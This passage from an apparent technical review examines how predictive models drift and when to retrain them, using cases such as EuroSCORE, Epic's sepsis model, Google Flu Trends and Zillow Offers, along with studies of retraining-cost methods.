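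Two series of operations, the first from Britain and Ireland and the second from Britain alone, show what followed. Van Calster and colleagues summarise the larger series, which covers 317,292 operations. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* gives the figures by age.

| Patients | Average predicted mortality, start and end | Observed mortality, start and end |
|---|---|---|
| All ages, 2001 to 2011 | 5.6%, 7.6% | 4.1%, 2.8% |
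| Aged 70 to 79, 2002 to 2016 | 7.9%, 10.6% | 5.1%, 3.0% |
| Aged 80 and over, 2002 to 2016 | 14.2%, 15.0% | 8.9%, 4.4% |

Predicted mortality rose because of covariate shift. Patients were older on average and more of them had recently had a heart attack, which a risk score should reflect. *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model* attributes the fall in deaths to better care around the operation. This is concept drift, since a patient with the same characteristics became more likely to survive. In 2001 the score overestimated mortality by a factor of about 1.4. Had that factor stayed the same, a predicted mortality of 7.6% in 2011 would have meant that about 5.6% of patients died, twice the actual share.

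EuroSCORE still ranked patients well by risk, but its predicted death rates could mislead anyone using them to compare hospitals. A hospital that lost 5% of its patients in 2011, when the score predicted 7.6%, would have appeared to do a third better than expected, although its death rate was nearly double the average for the series.

EuroSCORE II, the successor to EuroSCORE, did not come out until 2012, about 13 years after the original. Jenkins and colleagues point out that with gaps this long, doctors may already have made wrong decisions before anyone checks the model. They also note that if the rate of an outcome changes steadily over five years of data collection, a model fitted to all the data matches the middle of the period, so it is already about two and a half years out of date when collection ends.

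EuroSCORE II is also out of date, or at least newer models perform better. *Comparison of machine learning techniques in prediction of mortality following cardiac surgery* compared it with models fitted to the same 18 inputs, using 227,087 British operations from 2012 to 2019. On the later operations, boosted trees reached an AUROC of 0.834 against about 0.818 for EuroSCORE II, but neither they nor a refitted logistic regression had significantly better calibration. The newer models were trained on recent British data, so the gap may not be due to their flexibility. They also got worse over time. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* reports strong evidence of decline on at least three of five measures for every model it studied.

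### More alerts from the same number of patients

Models can also age only mildly, or age at one hospital and not at another. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, a community hospital and a centre for heart disease and diabetes. They then applied each network to data from later years, up to 2021.

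The AUROCs did not change significantly at either hospital. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium at the community hospital and slightly for sepsis at the heart centre, but not for kidney injury. The researchers suspect the labels are responsible. They identified kidney injury with fixed rules based mainly on laboratory values, but they identified sepsis and delirium from the codes staff enter at discharge, which are affected by changing coding habits.

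Alert rates diverged more between hospitals. At the community hospital, the sepsis model raised an alert for 119 of every 1,000 patients in 2018 and 172 in 2021, although about 17 per 1,000 had sepsis in both years. The rise began before the pandemic. Patients' records were getting longer, which gave the model more data that could trigger an alert, but records also lengthened at the heart centre, where alert rates stayed level.

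Cabanillas Silva and colleagues nevertheless found no significant loss of net benefit, which counts the cases a model catches and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. This is largely because the penalty is small. At the sepsis model's alert threshold of 2.67%, about 36 false alarms count as much as one missed case. Even if all 53 extra alerts per 1,000 patients were false, they would lower net benefit only as much as missing about 1.5 cases. A nurse who has to answer the alerts might weigh them differently. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues mention another hospital that shut down its sepsis predictions during the pandemic after the alert rate more than doubled.

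The study is a replay, and several of its authors work for Dedalus, a hospital software vendor. It also scored each patient at the end of the stay, when the record was complete. The AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 are therefore higher than doctors could expect on the first day, when a warning is most useful.

### The Epic Sepsis Model as a failure to transfer

Most of the evidence against the Epic Sepsis Model concerns differences between hospitals rather than decline over time, although the model is often cited as an example of decay. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The first version was a penalised logistic regression. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from tests at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three independent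 studies and found an AUROC of 0.65. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on admitted patients in which the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, uses boosted trees and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems.

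| Version | AUROC across the four systems | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.65 to 0.84 | 7% to 14% |
| Second, adjusted to each site | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |

Both versions alerted on 60% of sepsis cases in this comparison. The old version's AUROC varied by 0.19 between health systems over roughly the same period, so its age cannot be the main explanation. Wong and colleagues name other likely causes, including its use of antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, and doctors in different hospitals order them at different points.

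The second version is newer, more flexible and adjusted to each hospital, and its developers also fixed earlier faults in the method, so the comparison cannot show which of these changes helped. Hospitals still differ after the adjustment. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would have to set its alert at a score of 14 and Emory, in Atlanta, at 37. Wong and colleagues followed the new version for between two and about seventeen months after its introduction, which is too short to show how its performance will change over the long term.

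A model's measured performance also depends on whether researchers evaluate it by patient or by prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined the second version without local adjustment at three hospitals around Boston. Using each patient's highest score, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. When they evaluated the predictions hour by hour, as doctors see them, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital that changes its evaluation method from one year to the next could easily mistake the difference for drift.

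### When the model changes the outcome

A live system's record covers only what happened while that system was in use. It cannot show how another model would have performed on the same ward unless someone ran that model alongside it. It also cannot show what would have happened to the patients if staff had ignored the predictions.

A model whose correct predictions help staff prevent events can look exactly like an outdated, overconfident one. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk and another 100 a 10% risk. Staff treat the first group early, which halves their risk, and the hospital then records 20 events in the first group and 10 in the second. The model's calibration slope is 0.45, worse than any slope in Kopanitsa's study.

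Kopanitsa acknowledges this feedback but did not model it. The results give reason to take it seriously, because the two systems whose calibration fell most, A and B, were the two that prompted staff to act, one through a list of patients for the ward team to review and the other through live alerts. The effect of feedback alone should appear as soon as a system goes live, so the continuing decline suggests either real drift or staff relying on the system more and more. Feedback could also bias System A's results in the opposite direction, because a high score might persuade doctors to transfer a patient to intensive care, which is the outcome the model predicts.

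Sepsis alerts have the same ambiguity. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection if doctors had ordered a culture of a body fluid and given antibiotics. An alert that prompts those steps can help create the diagnosis that makes it look correct. If the antibiotics then prevent organ failure, the patient does not meet the definition of sepsis, and the same alert looks like a false alarm. The overall sepsis rate stayed in line with earlier years after the new version was introduced. There is therefore no sign of a large net effect, but two opposite effects could have cancelled out.

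Retraining on such records is risky. In the invented example, a refitted model would predict a 20% risk for patients like those in the first group. If the ward's alert threshold is 30%, the alerts stop, staff no longer treat these patients early, and their risk returns to 40%.

Hospitals can prevent a model's predictions from affecting treatment by running it silently, so that nobody sees them. The Boston hospitals did this with Epic's second version. Replays such as the kidney injury study have the same advantage. Silent running works less well if another system is sending alerts at the same time. At Wong and colleagues' four sites, the first version ran silently while the second was prompting doctors, so the outcomes for both versions reflect the second version's effects on treatment.

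## Failures reported from business and public health, and surveys of practitioners

Companies rarely publish the kind of long record that hospitals keep. Outsiders usually hear of a failed model because it lost a lot of money or because they could check its predictions themselves, so the known cases can't show how common such failures are. The explanation for a failure also often comes from the company that ran the model. Google Flu Trends is unusually well documented because anyone could compare its estimates with official figures. Much less is public about the pricing system of Zillow Offers, a house-buying business that closed in 2021.

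### Google Flu Trends in the swine flu pandemic

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor about flu. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published the share of doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat, but released each week's figure six days after the week ended and often revised it later. Google could produce an estimate from searches as soon as the week was over.

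To build the model, Google's engineers started with 50 million common search queries and kept about 45 whose frequency had closely followed the CDC's figures over a few past winters. They then fitted a straight line relating these queries' combined share of all searches to the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, with both shares on a log-odds scale.

Google Flu Trends first failed in 2009, after swine flu reached the United States that spring. In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (2011), Cook, Conrad and colleagues at Google and the CDC found that the original model's estimates were on average 1.4 percentage points too low between March and December, more than five times its average error in earlier seasons. In the first wave, from March to August, the correlation between its estimates and the CDC's figures was only 0.29.

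People with flu were searching differently. Queries about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia made up 48% of the original model's search volume, and people made fewer of them than expected from the number of doctor visits. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still followed the official figures closely. This is good evidence of concept drift, because the same number of searches now corresponded to more doctor visits. The reason is less certain, but Cook and colleagues suggest that people may use different words when they fall ill in summer, and that people with mild symptoms were quicker to see a doctor in the first weeks of the pandemic.

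Google released a retrained model on 24 September 2009, about six months after the first wave began. It used about 160 queries, only 11 of them from the old model, and relied mainly on searches about flu symptoms. Its correlation with the CDC's figures for the first wave was 0.945, but those months were in its training data. The autumn wave was a better test because most of it came later. The new model's typical error for that wave was 0.7 points, compared with 2.3 for the old one.

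### Two years of overestimates

Cook and colleagues wrote that Google would keep updating the model every year, but it did not. In *Google Disease Trends*, the company's own account of what went wrong next, Copeland, Romano and colleagues explain that the team left the 2009 model unchanged because it had performed well enough in later seasons.

*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that Google Flu Trends overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. At the beginning of 2012, it estimated that 2.86% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, when the CDC's figure was 1.74%. The estimate was already almost 65% too high, but the error looked small in percentage points, the measure Google's team used when it evaluated the model after every season.

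The problem attracted public attention about 17 months after the run of overestimates began. On 26 January 2013, Keith Winstein at MIT charted a gap of 6.3 points in *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity* (Winstein, 2013), and *Nature* reported the discrepancy the following month. Waiting for outcome data cannot explain the delay, since the CDC had been publishing the correct figures every week.

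Copeland and colleagues later used several alternative models to recalculate the estimates for the worst weeks. One was the same model refitted on data from 2003 to 2012. Another used elastic net, a regression method that gives each query its own weight and penalises large weights.

| Week starting | CDC | Model in use | Same model, refitted | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 6.17% | 5.26% |
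| 30 December 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 6.38% | 5.15% |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 7.62% | 6.20% |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 8.21% | 5.82% |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 7.44% | 5.39% |

Over these five weeks, refitting would have reduced the average error from 4.6 points to 2.4. So about half of the error came from using an old model when a retrained one was possible. The rest would have remained even if Google had kept its promise of annual updates. Elastic net reduced the average error to 1.1 points, but the engineers chose it after seeing this season's data, so the comparison is biased in its favor.

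A much simpler correction would have worked about as well. In the week of 6 January, the model's estimate was 2.33 times the CDC's figure. Dividing the next week's estimate of 10.56% by 2.33 gives 4.5%, almost exactly the CDC's figure. Over the last four weeks in the table, this correction leaves an average error of 0.8 points, compared with 5.2 for the uncorrected model and 1.2 for elastic net. This crude recalibration works because the errors persisted from one week to the next. However, the calculation uses CDC figures that may include later revisions.

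### Disputed causes and further revisions

Google attributed the error to heavy news coverage of flu in the winter of 2012–13, which Copeland and colleagues argue led healthy but worried people to search for flu. The system had a filter for such surges, but the team had designed it for spikes of three to seven days, and this one lasted a whole season.

Lazer and colleagues doubt this explanation. Bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009 probably received at least as much coverage, and Google's chart of news volume appears to begin in 2010, which would exclude both. The overestimates also began in 2011, well before the coverage that Google blamed. The researchers suspect that changes to Google's search engine were at least partly responsible. In 2011 and 2012 the company started suggesting related searches and showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Either change could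 have increased flu searches even if no more people had flu.

Both explanations describe concept drift, and the repeated overestimates are strong evidence that the relation between searches and doctor visits had changed. Outsiders could not determine which explanation was right, because Google kept the list of queries secret. Google had reason to do so, since searches for one of the queries rose immediately when the New York Times printed it in 2008. But Lazer and colleagues had difficulty even with the data that Google did publish. A file labelled as the 2009 model's results actually contained the 2008 model's, and their attempts to contact the team failed.

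In 2013 Google adopted elastic net regression for Flu Trends and reduced the influence of searches during surges of news coverage. The following season, the model's estimates were too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and its peak was about 30% above the CDC's. For 2014–15, Google introduced a model that took in official figures during the season (Stefansen, 2014, *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*). It was not much better than earlier versions, and Google stopped publishing estimates in August 2015 without giving a reason.

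### A forecast from the latest observation

Gigerenzer's use of Flu Trends as a warning against complex models rests on a comparison with one very short rule. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, predicted that each week's share of flu-related doctor visits would equal the CDC's figure for the week before:

p(t) = o(t − 1)

Here p(t) is the prediction for week t and o(t − 1) is the observed figure for the previous week. The rule has no parameters to fit. From March 2007 to August 2015, its average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Flu Trends. The rule was also more accurate than Flu Trends in most weeks in each of the country's ten regions.

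The two methods were roughly equal in timing. The CDC released the previous week's figure on Friday, and the archived Flu Trends estimates date from about the Saturday of the same week. But Google updated its estimate daily, so earlier in the week a user of the rule would have had to rely on a CDC figure one week older.

The main comparison gave the rule an advantage by using the CDC's final figures, because the rule's user would have had only the first release on the day of the forecast. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated the analysis with first releases, the rule still had a lower average error than Flu Trends (0.27 versus 0.42), but by a smaller margin.

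A bigger difference is that the rule received a new outcome every week, whereas Google's model received none during the season for most of the time it was in use. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tested a regression on the previous week's figure, refitted every week, and it performed almost the same as the rule. The rule therefore did well because it used fresh outcomes, and having no numbers to fit gave it no visible advantage.

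Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, makes this case in general terms, arguing that the researchers confuse simplicity with adaptability. If the average level of flu suddenly jumps, a model built around the old average stays wrong until someone updates it. The rule, which repeats the previous week's figure, is wrong for one week and then starts from the new level. A complex model can also adapt in this way. The rule underpredicts during exponential growth. If the share of visits rises from 1% to 2%, 4% and 8% in successive weeks, the rule predicts 1%, 2% and 4% for the last three weeks, half the true figure each time.

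Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, offered a second rule, which assumes that the latest change will repeat. In the example, it predicts 3% when the true figure is 4% and 6% when it is 8%, still a quarter too low each time. On the real flu data, this rule's average error in percentage points was only slightly lower than the first rule's, and its average percentage error was higher.

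A fair test of whether fresh outcomes make the difference gives them to the search model too. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) did this with a random forest, refitted every week, that combined the Flu Trends estimates with official figures from recent weeks. It used only the data available at the time. The table gives mean squared errors, so lower is better.

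| Seasons | Official figures alone | Flu Trends alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11, 2011–12, 2013–14 and 2014–15 | 0.301 | 0.382 | 0.215 |
| 2012–13 | 0.431 | 5.753 | 0.617 |

In ordinary seasons, the searches contained useful information that was not yet in the official figures. In 2012–13, combining the two sources avoided most of the failure but was still less accurate than using the official figures alone. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* also supports combining them. Adding Flu Trends to past flu levels in a constantly updated model reduced the average error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on the length of the training period.

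Average error also does not capture some of what health officials wanted. Copeland and colleagues describe the start and peak of the season as their main targets and the exact level as secondary. A forecast that repeats last week's figure always shows the peak a week late. Such a forecast also needs official figures, which the CDC did not publish for individual states until the 2017–18 season. Flu Trends covered states, but Kandula and Shaman found much larger errors there than in the wider regions.

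The comparison fairly tests whether Flu Trends improved on freely available official figures, and by average error it did not. However, the result is weak evidence about model capacity. Katsikopoulos and colleagues call Flu Trends a black box, which it was for anyone outside Google, but until 2013 its final formula was a linear function of one query total. The flexibility was in choosing queries from a pool of 50 million, which made chance matches likely. Elastic net and the random forest both had more flexible formulas than the original model and were more accurate in the bad season.

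### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 through Zillow Offers, which paid owners cash, renovated the houses and resold them. According to a shareholder letter quoted by WRAL TechWire, the business depended on forecasting prices accurately three to six months ahead, and the company had set limits of plus or minus two percentage points on profitability per home.

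Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 in the third quarter of 2021 (Michigan Public, 2021). It then reduced the stated value of its housing inventory by about $304 million because it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for, and it predicted another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter (Zillow, 2021). The reduction averages about $31,000 per home bought in the third quarter. Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to investors for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so the overpayment was roughly 8% of a typical price.

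The reported losses vary because they cover different things. The $304 million is only the reduction in the value of the homes Zillow held. The property news service Inman (2021) reported a loss of $422 million for the whole Homes segment, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported a loss of more than $380 million for Zillow Offers.

In mid-October, Zillow stopped buying homes for the rest of the year. It first blamed a lack of workers and capacity and did not mention forecasts. On 2 November it closed the home-buying business and announced that it would dismiss a quarter of its staff. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that home prices had proved far less predictable than the company had expected. It is unclear when the company first knew that its prices were wrong. Such mistakes can take months to appear, because a buyer who overpays in July may not learn the resale price until autumn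 or winter.

The housing market had changed. Fortune (2021) cites Bank of America figures on sales of homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000, the range in which Zillow seems to have bought most. Sales in May 2021 were 48% higher than a year earlier, but annual growth later fell to about 3%. These figures do not measure prices, but a model fitted to the boom could easily have overestimated how fast prices would keep rising.

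The shareholder letter cites the pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market and the record rise in prices that followed. Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing research firm Zonda, similarly said in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* (2021) that "COVID broke our models". The pandemic may well have hurt economists' forecasts in general, but its timing does not fit Zillow's losses perfectly. By the third quarter of 2021, about 18 months into the pandemic, the company had data on the freeze and on much of the boom, but the slowdown was new.

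### Other explanations for Zillow's losses

A company can overpay for houses even if its model is accurate on average and the market stays the same. Suppose it offers the model's estimate for homes that are each worth $400,000, and the estimates are $20,000 too high half the time and $20,000 too low the other half. Owners who know what their homes are worth reject the low offers and accept the high ones, so the company pays $420,000 for every home it buys. Economists call this adverse selection, and retraining on newer prices would not remove it. Measuring the model's accuracy on all homes would not reveal it either, because the company loses money only on the offers that owners accept.

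Pricing policy could have the same effect, because managers who want to grow quickly can add a margin to the model's estimate to attract more sellers. Zillow was expanding quickly, buying more than three homes for each one it sold, but these totals do not show whether its offers exceeded its own estimates.

Operational problems contributed to Zillow's difficulties. Krechevsky (2021), in *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff*, reports that the Homes segment earned $1.2 billion in the quarter, below the expected $1.45 billion, mainly because the company could not renovate and resell homes fast enough. Delays also make forecasting harder, because a house planned for sale in August but not listed until November is exposed to three more months of price changes.

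Barton also had financial reasons for his decision. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes Zillow as saying in a company statement that the business would become consistently profitable only at a large scale, which would require too much capital and make its earnings too volatile. Better forecasts might therefore not have kept the business open.

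Distribution shift is a plausible cause of Zillow's loss, but the evidence is much weaker than for Flu Trends, where Google's engineers compared the live model with a refitted one on the same weeks. An equivalent test for Zillow would be to refit its pricing model on data up to the summer of 2021 and measure how much of the overpayment disappeared, separately for accepted and rejected offers. A large fall in overpayment would suggest that the model was outdated. If accepted offers stayed too high while the average over all offers was about right, adverse selection would be the better explanation.

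### First responses, and what practitioners told NIST

Google retrained its model during the swine flu pandemic, but in 2013 it left the inaccurate model in service for months after the chart and the *Nature* report while engineers prepared a new method. They could have used the CDC's latest figures to correct the model's output in the meantime. Zillow stopped making new offers on houses and then withdrew from the business. With thousands of houses unsold, stopping first was sensible whichever explanation was right, because every new purchase risked adding to the loss. Google had no money tied up in its flu estimates, which may be one reason it was slower to act.

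Three cases can't show what teams usually do. Surveys of practitioners could, but many come from companies that sell monitoring software and benefit from reports of frequent failure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) doesn't sell such software. In 2025, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops with practitioners and reviewed the literature on how organisations monitor AI systems after release. Its report (NIST, 2026) groups the findings by category of monitoring and lists the gaps, barriers and open questions in each.

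Workshop participants repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods, and the same request recurred in publications. The methods included field studies, which observe a system in use, and incident monitoring, which collects reports of failures. NIST describes both as crucial because AI systems vary and can behave unpredictably. The requests suggest that many organisations lack an agreed way to find failures, let alone to choose between rolling back, adding a rule and retraining. However, workshops attract people who already take monitoring seriously, and a list of challenges does not measure how often models fail or how long the failures last.

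Flu Trends also shows that monitoring is of little use unless someone has decided in advance which results require action. Google could compare its estimate with the correct figure every week and reviewed the model every year, but it kept the 2009 version through a season in which almost every estimate was too high. A limit on relative error, or on the number of consecutive weeks with errors in the same direction, would have triggered a warning in the winter of 2011–12, a year before the worst estimates.

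## Studies of when retraining pays for itself

Google left its flu model unchanged for too long, but a team that retrains too often wastes money and risks introducing new faults. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) expresses the costs of errors and retraining in the same units, so that a team can compare retraining schedules by total cost.

### Errors plus retraining

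Divide the time ahead into T steps, such as months. At each step the team either retrains the model or keeps the one it has. The total cost is:

C = cR + eN × [pe(r(1), 1) + pe(r(2), 2) + … + pe(r(T), T)]

- **c** is the cost of one retraining, including computing, new outcome data and checks, and **R** is the number of retrainings.
- **e** is the cost of one error and **N** is the number of predictions per step, so eN is what a step would cost if every prediction were wrong.
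- **r(t)** is the step of the latest retraining, counting step t itself.
- **pe(i, j)** is the expected error rate at step j of a model trained at step i. These values form a matrix of training dates and test dates, with error rates in place of accuracies.

Dividing everything by eN leaves a single cost ratio:

C / (eN) = αR + the sum of the error rates, where α = c / (eN)

If α is 0.04, one retraining costs as much as getting 4% of a month's predictions wrong. In this form, c, e and N are constant and every error costs the same. Regol and colleagues' method also works if the costs vary in a known way, but a bank, for example, can rarely predict what next year's missed frauds will cost.

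### A worked example

Suppose retraining costs $2,000, the model makes 10,000 predictions a month and each error costs $5. Then eN is $50,000 and α is 0.04. Suppose also that the error rate rises by one percentage point for each month of the model's age. A one-month-old model then makes 100 more errors a month than a new one, which costs $500, and a two-month-old model costs $1,000 more than a new one. If the team retrains every k months, the average monthly cost, leaving out the errors that even a new model makes, is:

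2,000/k + 250(k − 1)

| Interval | Retraining, per month | Extra errors, per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| 2 months | $1,000 | $250 | $1,250 |
| 3 months | $667 | $500 | $1,167 |
| 4 months | $500 | $750 | $1,250 |
| 6 months | $333 | $1,250 | $1,583 |
| 12 months | $167 | $2,750 | $2,917 |

Retraining every three months costs the least. In general, the best interval is close to √(2α/s), where α is proportional to the cost of retraining and s is the rise in the error rate per month. Here α is 0.04 and s is 0.01, which gives 2.8 months. Because of the square root, a hundredfold increase in the cost of retraining, to $200,000, lengthens the interval only about tenfold, to about 28 months.

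The square root also reduces the effect of a wrong cost estimate. A team that wrongly believes retraining costs $4,000 will retrain every four months, and one that believes it costs $1,000 will retrain every two. Either mistake costs only $83 a month more than the best schedule. Regol and colleagues found something similar when they gave two scheduling methods the wrong α on a dataset of video game reviews. Total cost rose by more than 1% only when α was far off, and setting it too high was worse than setting it too low.

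The shape of the decline matters more. The 28-month answer depends on the error rate climbing until it is 27 points above a new model's. If it instead levels off at 12 points, one retraining can save at most $39,000 before the new model is as inaccurate as the old one was, so a retraining that costs $200,000 would never pay for itself. And if the error rate stays flat for a year and then jumps, retraining at any fixed interval will usually come too early or too late.

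### A limit on how often to retrain

Regol and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the number of retrainings in the optimal schedule. Let L be the largest difference in error rate between a model and its immediate successor, tested on the same data. After r retrainings, one more can help in at most T − r steps. In each of those steps, the new model is at most T − r steps more recent than the one it replaces, so it lowers the error rate by at most L(T − r). The extra retraining therefore reduces the summed error rate by at most L(T − r)², and it is worthwhile only if that bound is at least α.

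The published limit, R ≤ T − √(α/L), is too low by one. It would rule out a schedule that retrains at every step, even if retraining cost almost nothing. The argument above supports R ≤ T + 1 − √(α/L).

In the worked example, L is 0.01. Over 12 months with a $2,000 retraining cost, the limit is 11 retrainings, while the cheapest schedule has three or four. With a $200,000 cost, the limit is below zero, so retraining that year is not worthwhile. The limit is more useful for ruling out retraining altogether than for choosing a schedule, but it can fail to rule out retraining that isn't worthwhile. On one artificial dataset, retraining stopped being worthwhile at an α of about 0.5, but the published formula ruled it out only above 0.96.

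### Alarms, staleness estimates and forecasts

In practice, a team doesn't know how fast its model will age. Many teams use a drift alarm, a statistical test that signals when recent data differ from older data, and retrain whenever it goes off. ADWIN, a common alarm, can monitor the inputs, the outcomes or the model's errors. Drift alarms don't account for cost. A team can adjust an alarm's sensitivity, but nobody knows in advance which setting suits a particular α.

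CARA, a method that Mahadevan and Mathioudakis published in 2024, accounts for the cost of retraining. As Regol and colleagues describe it, CARA estimates the staleness cost, the extra loss from keeping an old model, from the model's errors on known cases, giving more weight to those that resemble the new ones. It then searches past data for the best rule of one of three kinds: retrain when the estimated cost passes a threshold, retrain when the accumulated cost does, or retrain at a fixed interval. CARA's original measure compares the old model's loss on new data with its loss on data from its own period, so harder cases can look like ageing. The rule also stays fixed after the search, even if later results show the model ageing faster than expected.

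Regol and colleagues' method, UPF, forecasts the missing cells of the error matrix, including those for models not yet trained. In most of their experiments, it starts with results from a few past models, covering 21 pairs of a model and a test period. A linear regression predicts the error rate from the training date, the test date, the gap between them and the latest change in the average inputs. UPF then estimates a range of possible total costs for retraining now and for keeping the current model, taking its own later decisions into account. To guard against unexpectedly high costs, it retrains if the 95th percentile of total cost is lower with retraining than without. After each step, it refits the regression with the new results.

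One test used electricity prices in New South Wales from eight successive periods, and the model predicted whether the price would rise or fall. Costs are in units of eN.

| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN alarm (5% level) | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| CARA (threshold rule) | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
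| Best schedule in hindsight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

The alarm triggered the same number of retrainings at both prices, so when retraining was expensive, it did worse than never retraining. When retraining was cheap, it did better than CARA, which hardly retrained. UPF was almost perfect at the high price but retrained far too rarely at the low one, less than half as often as the best schedule. The comparison leaves out the obvious alternative of retraining at every step. If that had matched the best schedule's 83% accuracy, its cost would have been about 2.16, less than UPF's.

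Across a range of α values, UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, and CARA narrowly beat it on the flight-delay dataset. UPF's lead over the next best method was 18% on wildlife photographs and 5% on electricity prices, but under 1% on three other datasets. In a preliminary test on the school portraits from Wild-Time, UPF scored 0.0120, compared with 0.0195 for the best version of CARA and 0.0105 for the best schedule in hindsight. On the game reviews, when the cost of retraining was low, UPF retrained about the right number of times but at the wrong moments.

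The researchers evaluated their own method over sequences of only eight steps, and they modified CARA to use its total loss estimate instead of the original difference. The results are still good evidence that a schedule should depend on the cost of retraining, but weaker evidence that UPF is the best way to choose one, particularly where retraining is cheap.

### The probability that something has changed

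A simpler rule comes from business forecasting. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, recommends retraining if:

P(shift) > churn cost / bias cost

P(shift) is the probability that the process behind the data has changed. The churn cost is what retraining costs if nothing has changed: engineers' time, computing and the risk that the new model is worse. The bias cost is the loss from using an outdated model until someone corrects it.

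Katz, who leads a forecasting team at Airbnb, gives an example in which churn costs about $1,000 and bias costs $500 a day. If an outdated model would otherwise stay in use for ten days, the bias would cost $5,000, so the team should retrain once it thinks a shift is more than 20% likely. If the model would stay in use for only two days, retraining would just break even if a shift were certain.

A conventional alarm goes off when recent errors would be unlikely if the process were stable, regardless of what bad forecasts cost. Katz's rule takes that cost into account, so weak evidence is enough to justify retraining when the cost is high, and even strong evidence may not be enough when it is low. This corrects the fault that made the conventional alarm so costly on the electricity data.

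It also assumes that retraining removes the whole loss. For Google Flu Trends in the winter of 2012–13, refitting would have removed only about half the error. If the same were true in Katz's example, retraining would save $2,500, not $5,000, and the required probability would double to 40%. The probability of a shift is also less useful when a model ages gradually. In the worked example, the error rate rises every month, so a shift is practically certain from the start, and it is more useful to estimate how much loss has built up.

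The probability of a shift, P(shift), is hard to estimate. Katz suggests raising the estimate around events such as price changes and product launches, and fitting a small "shadow" model to recent data. If the shadow model is clearly more accurate than the one in use, the data distribution has probably shifted. If both do badly, the problem may be in the data supply, which retraining won't fix.

In demand forecasting, a team can sometimes see a shift before the final outcomes arrive. Suppose a hotel's model has learned that 60% of guests book at least 30 days ahead, and the share falls to 40% as people book later. If 40 guests have booked for a night 30 days away, the model scales that up to 67, but 100 will come. The hotel will not see that error for a month, but it can see the change in booking times immediately. Katz describes a shift that average demand can hide. A 20% discount at a shop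 used to multiply sales by 2.5, but now multiplies them by only 1.6 because a competitor runs frequent promotions. Total sales may look stable while the model predicts too much during promotions and too little between them.

Katz offers an argument and invented examples but no experiment. The rule is also of little use for systems that learn from every new batch of data, or for organisations that cannot agree on what a bad forecast costs.

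### Ten schedules at Perth Children's Hospital

In the Perth replay, Williams and colleagues directly tested ten fixed retraining schedules by running the same admission model through five years of records under each one. The table gives the average daily gap between predicted and actual admissions, in beds, and the value for the median week.

| Retraining | Average bed error | Median week | AUROC |
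|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | 2.57 | 2.14 | 0.843 |
| Every two weeks | 2.61 | 2.17 | 0.843 |
| Every month | 2.73 | 2.15 | 0.844 |
| Every two months | 2.88 | 2.15 | 0.841 |
| Every three months | 3.69 | 2.48 | 0.842 |
| Every six months | 3.53 | 2.55 | 0.840 |
| Every year | 4.08 | 2.96 | 0.837 |
| Every two years | 3.94 | 2.82 | 0.831 |
| Every three years | 5.86 | 4.50 | 0.843 |
| Never | 7.69 | 8.06 | 0.822 |

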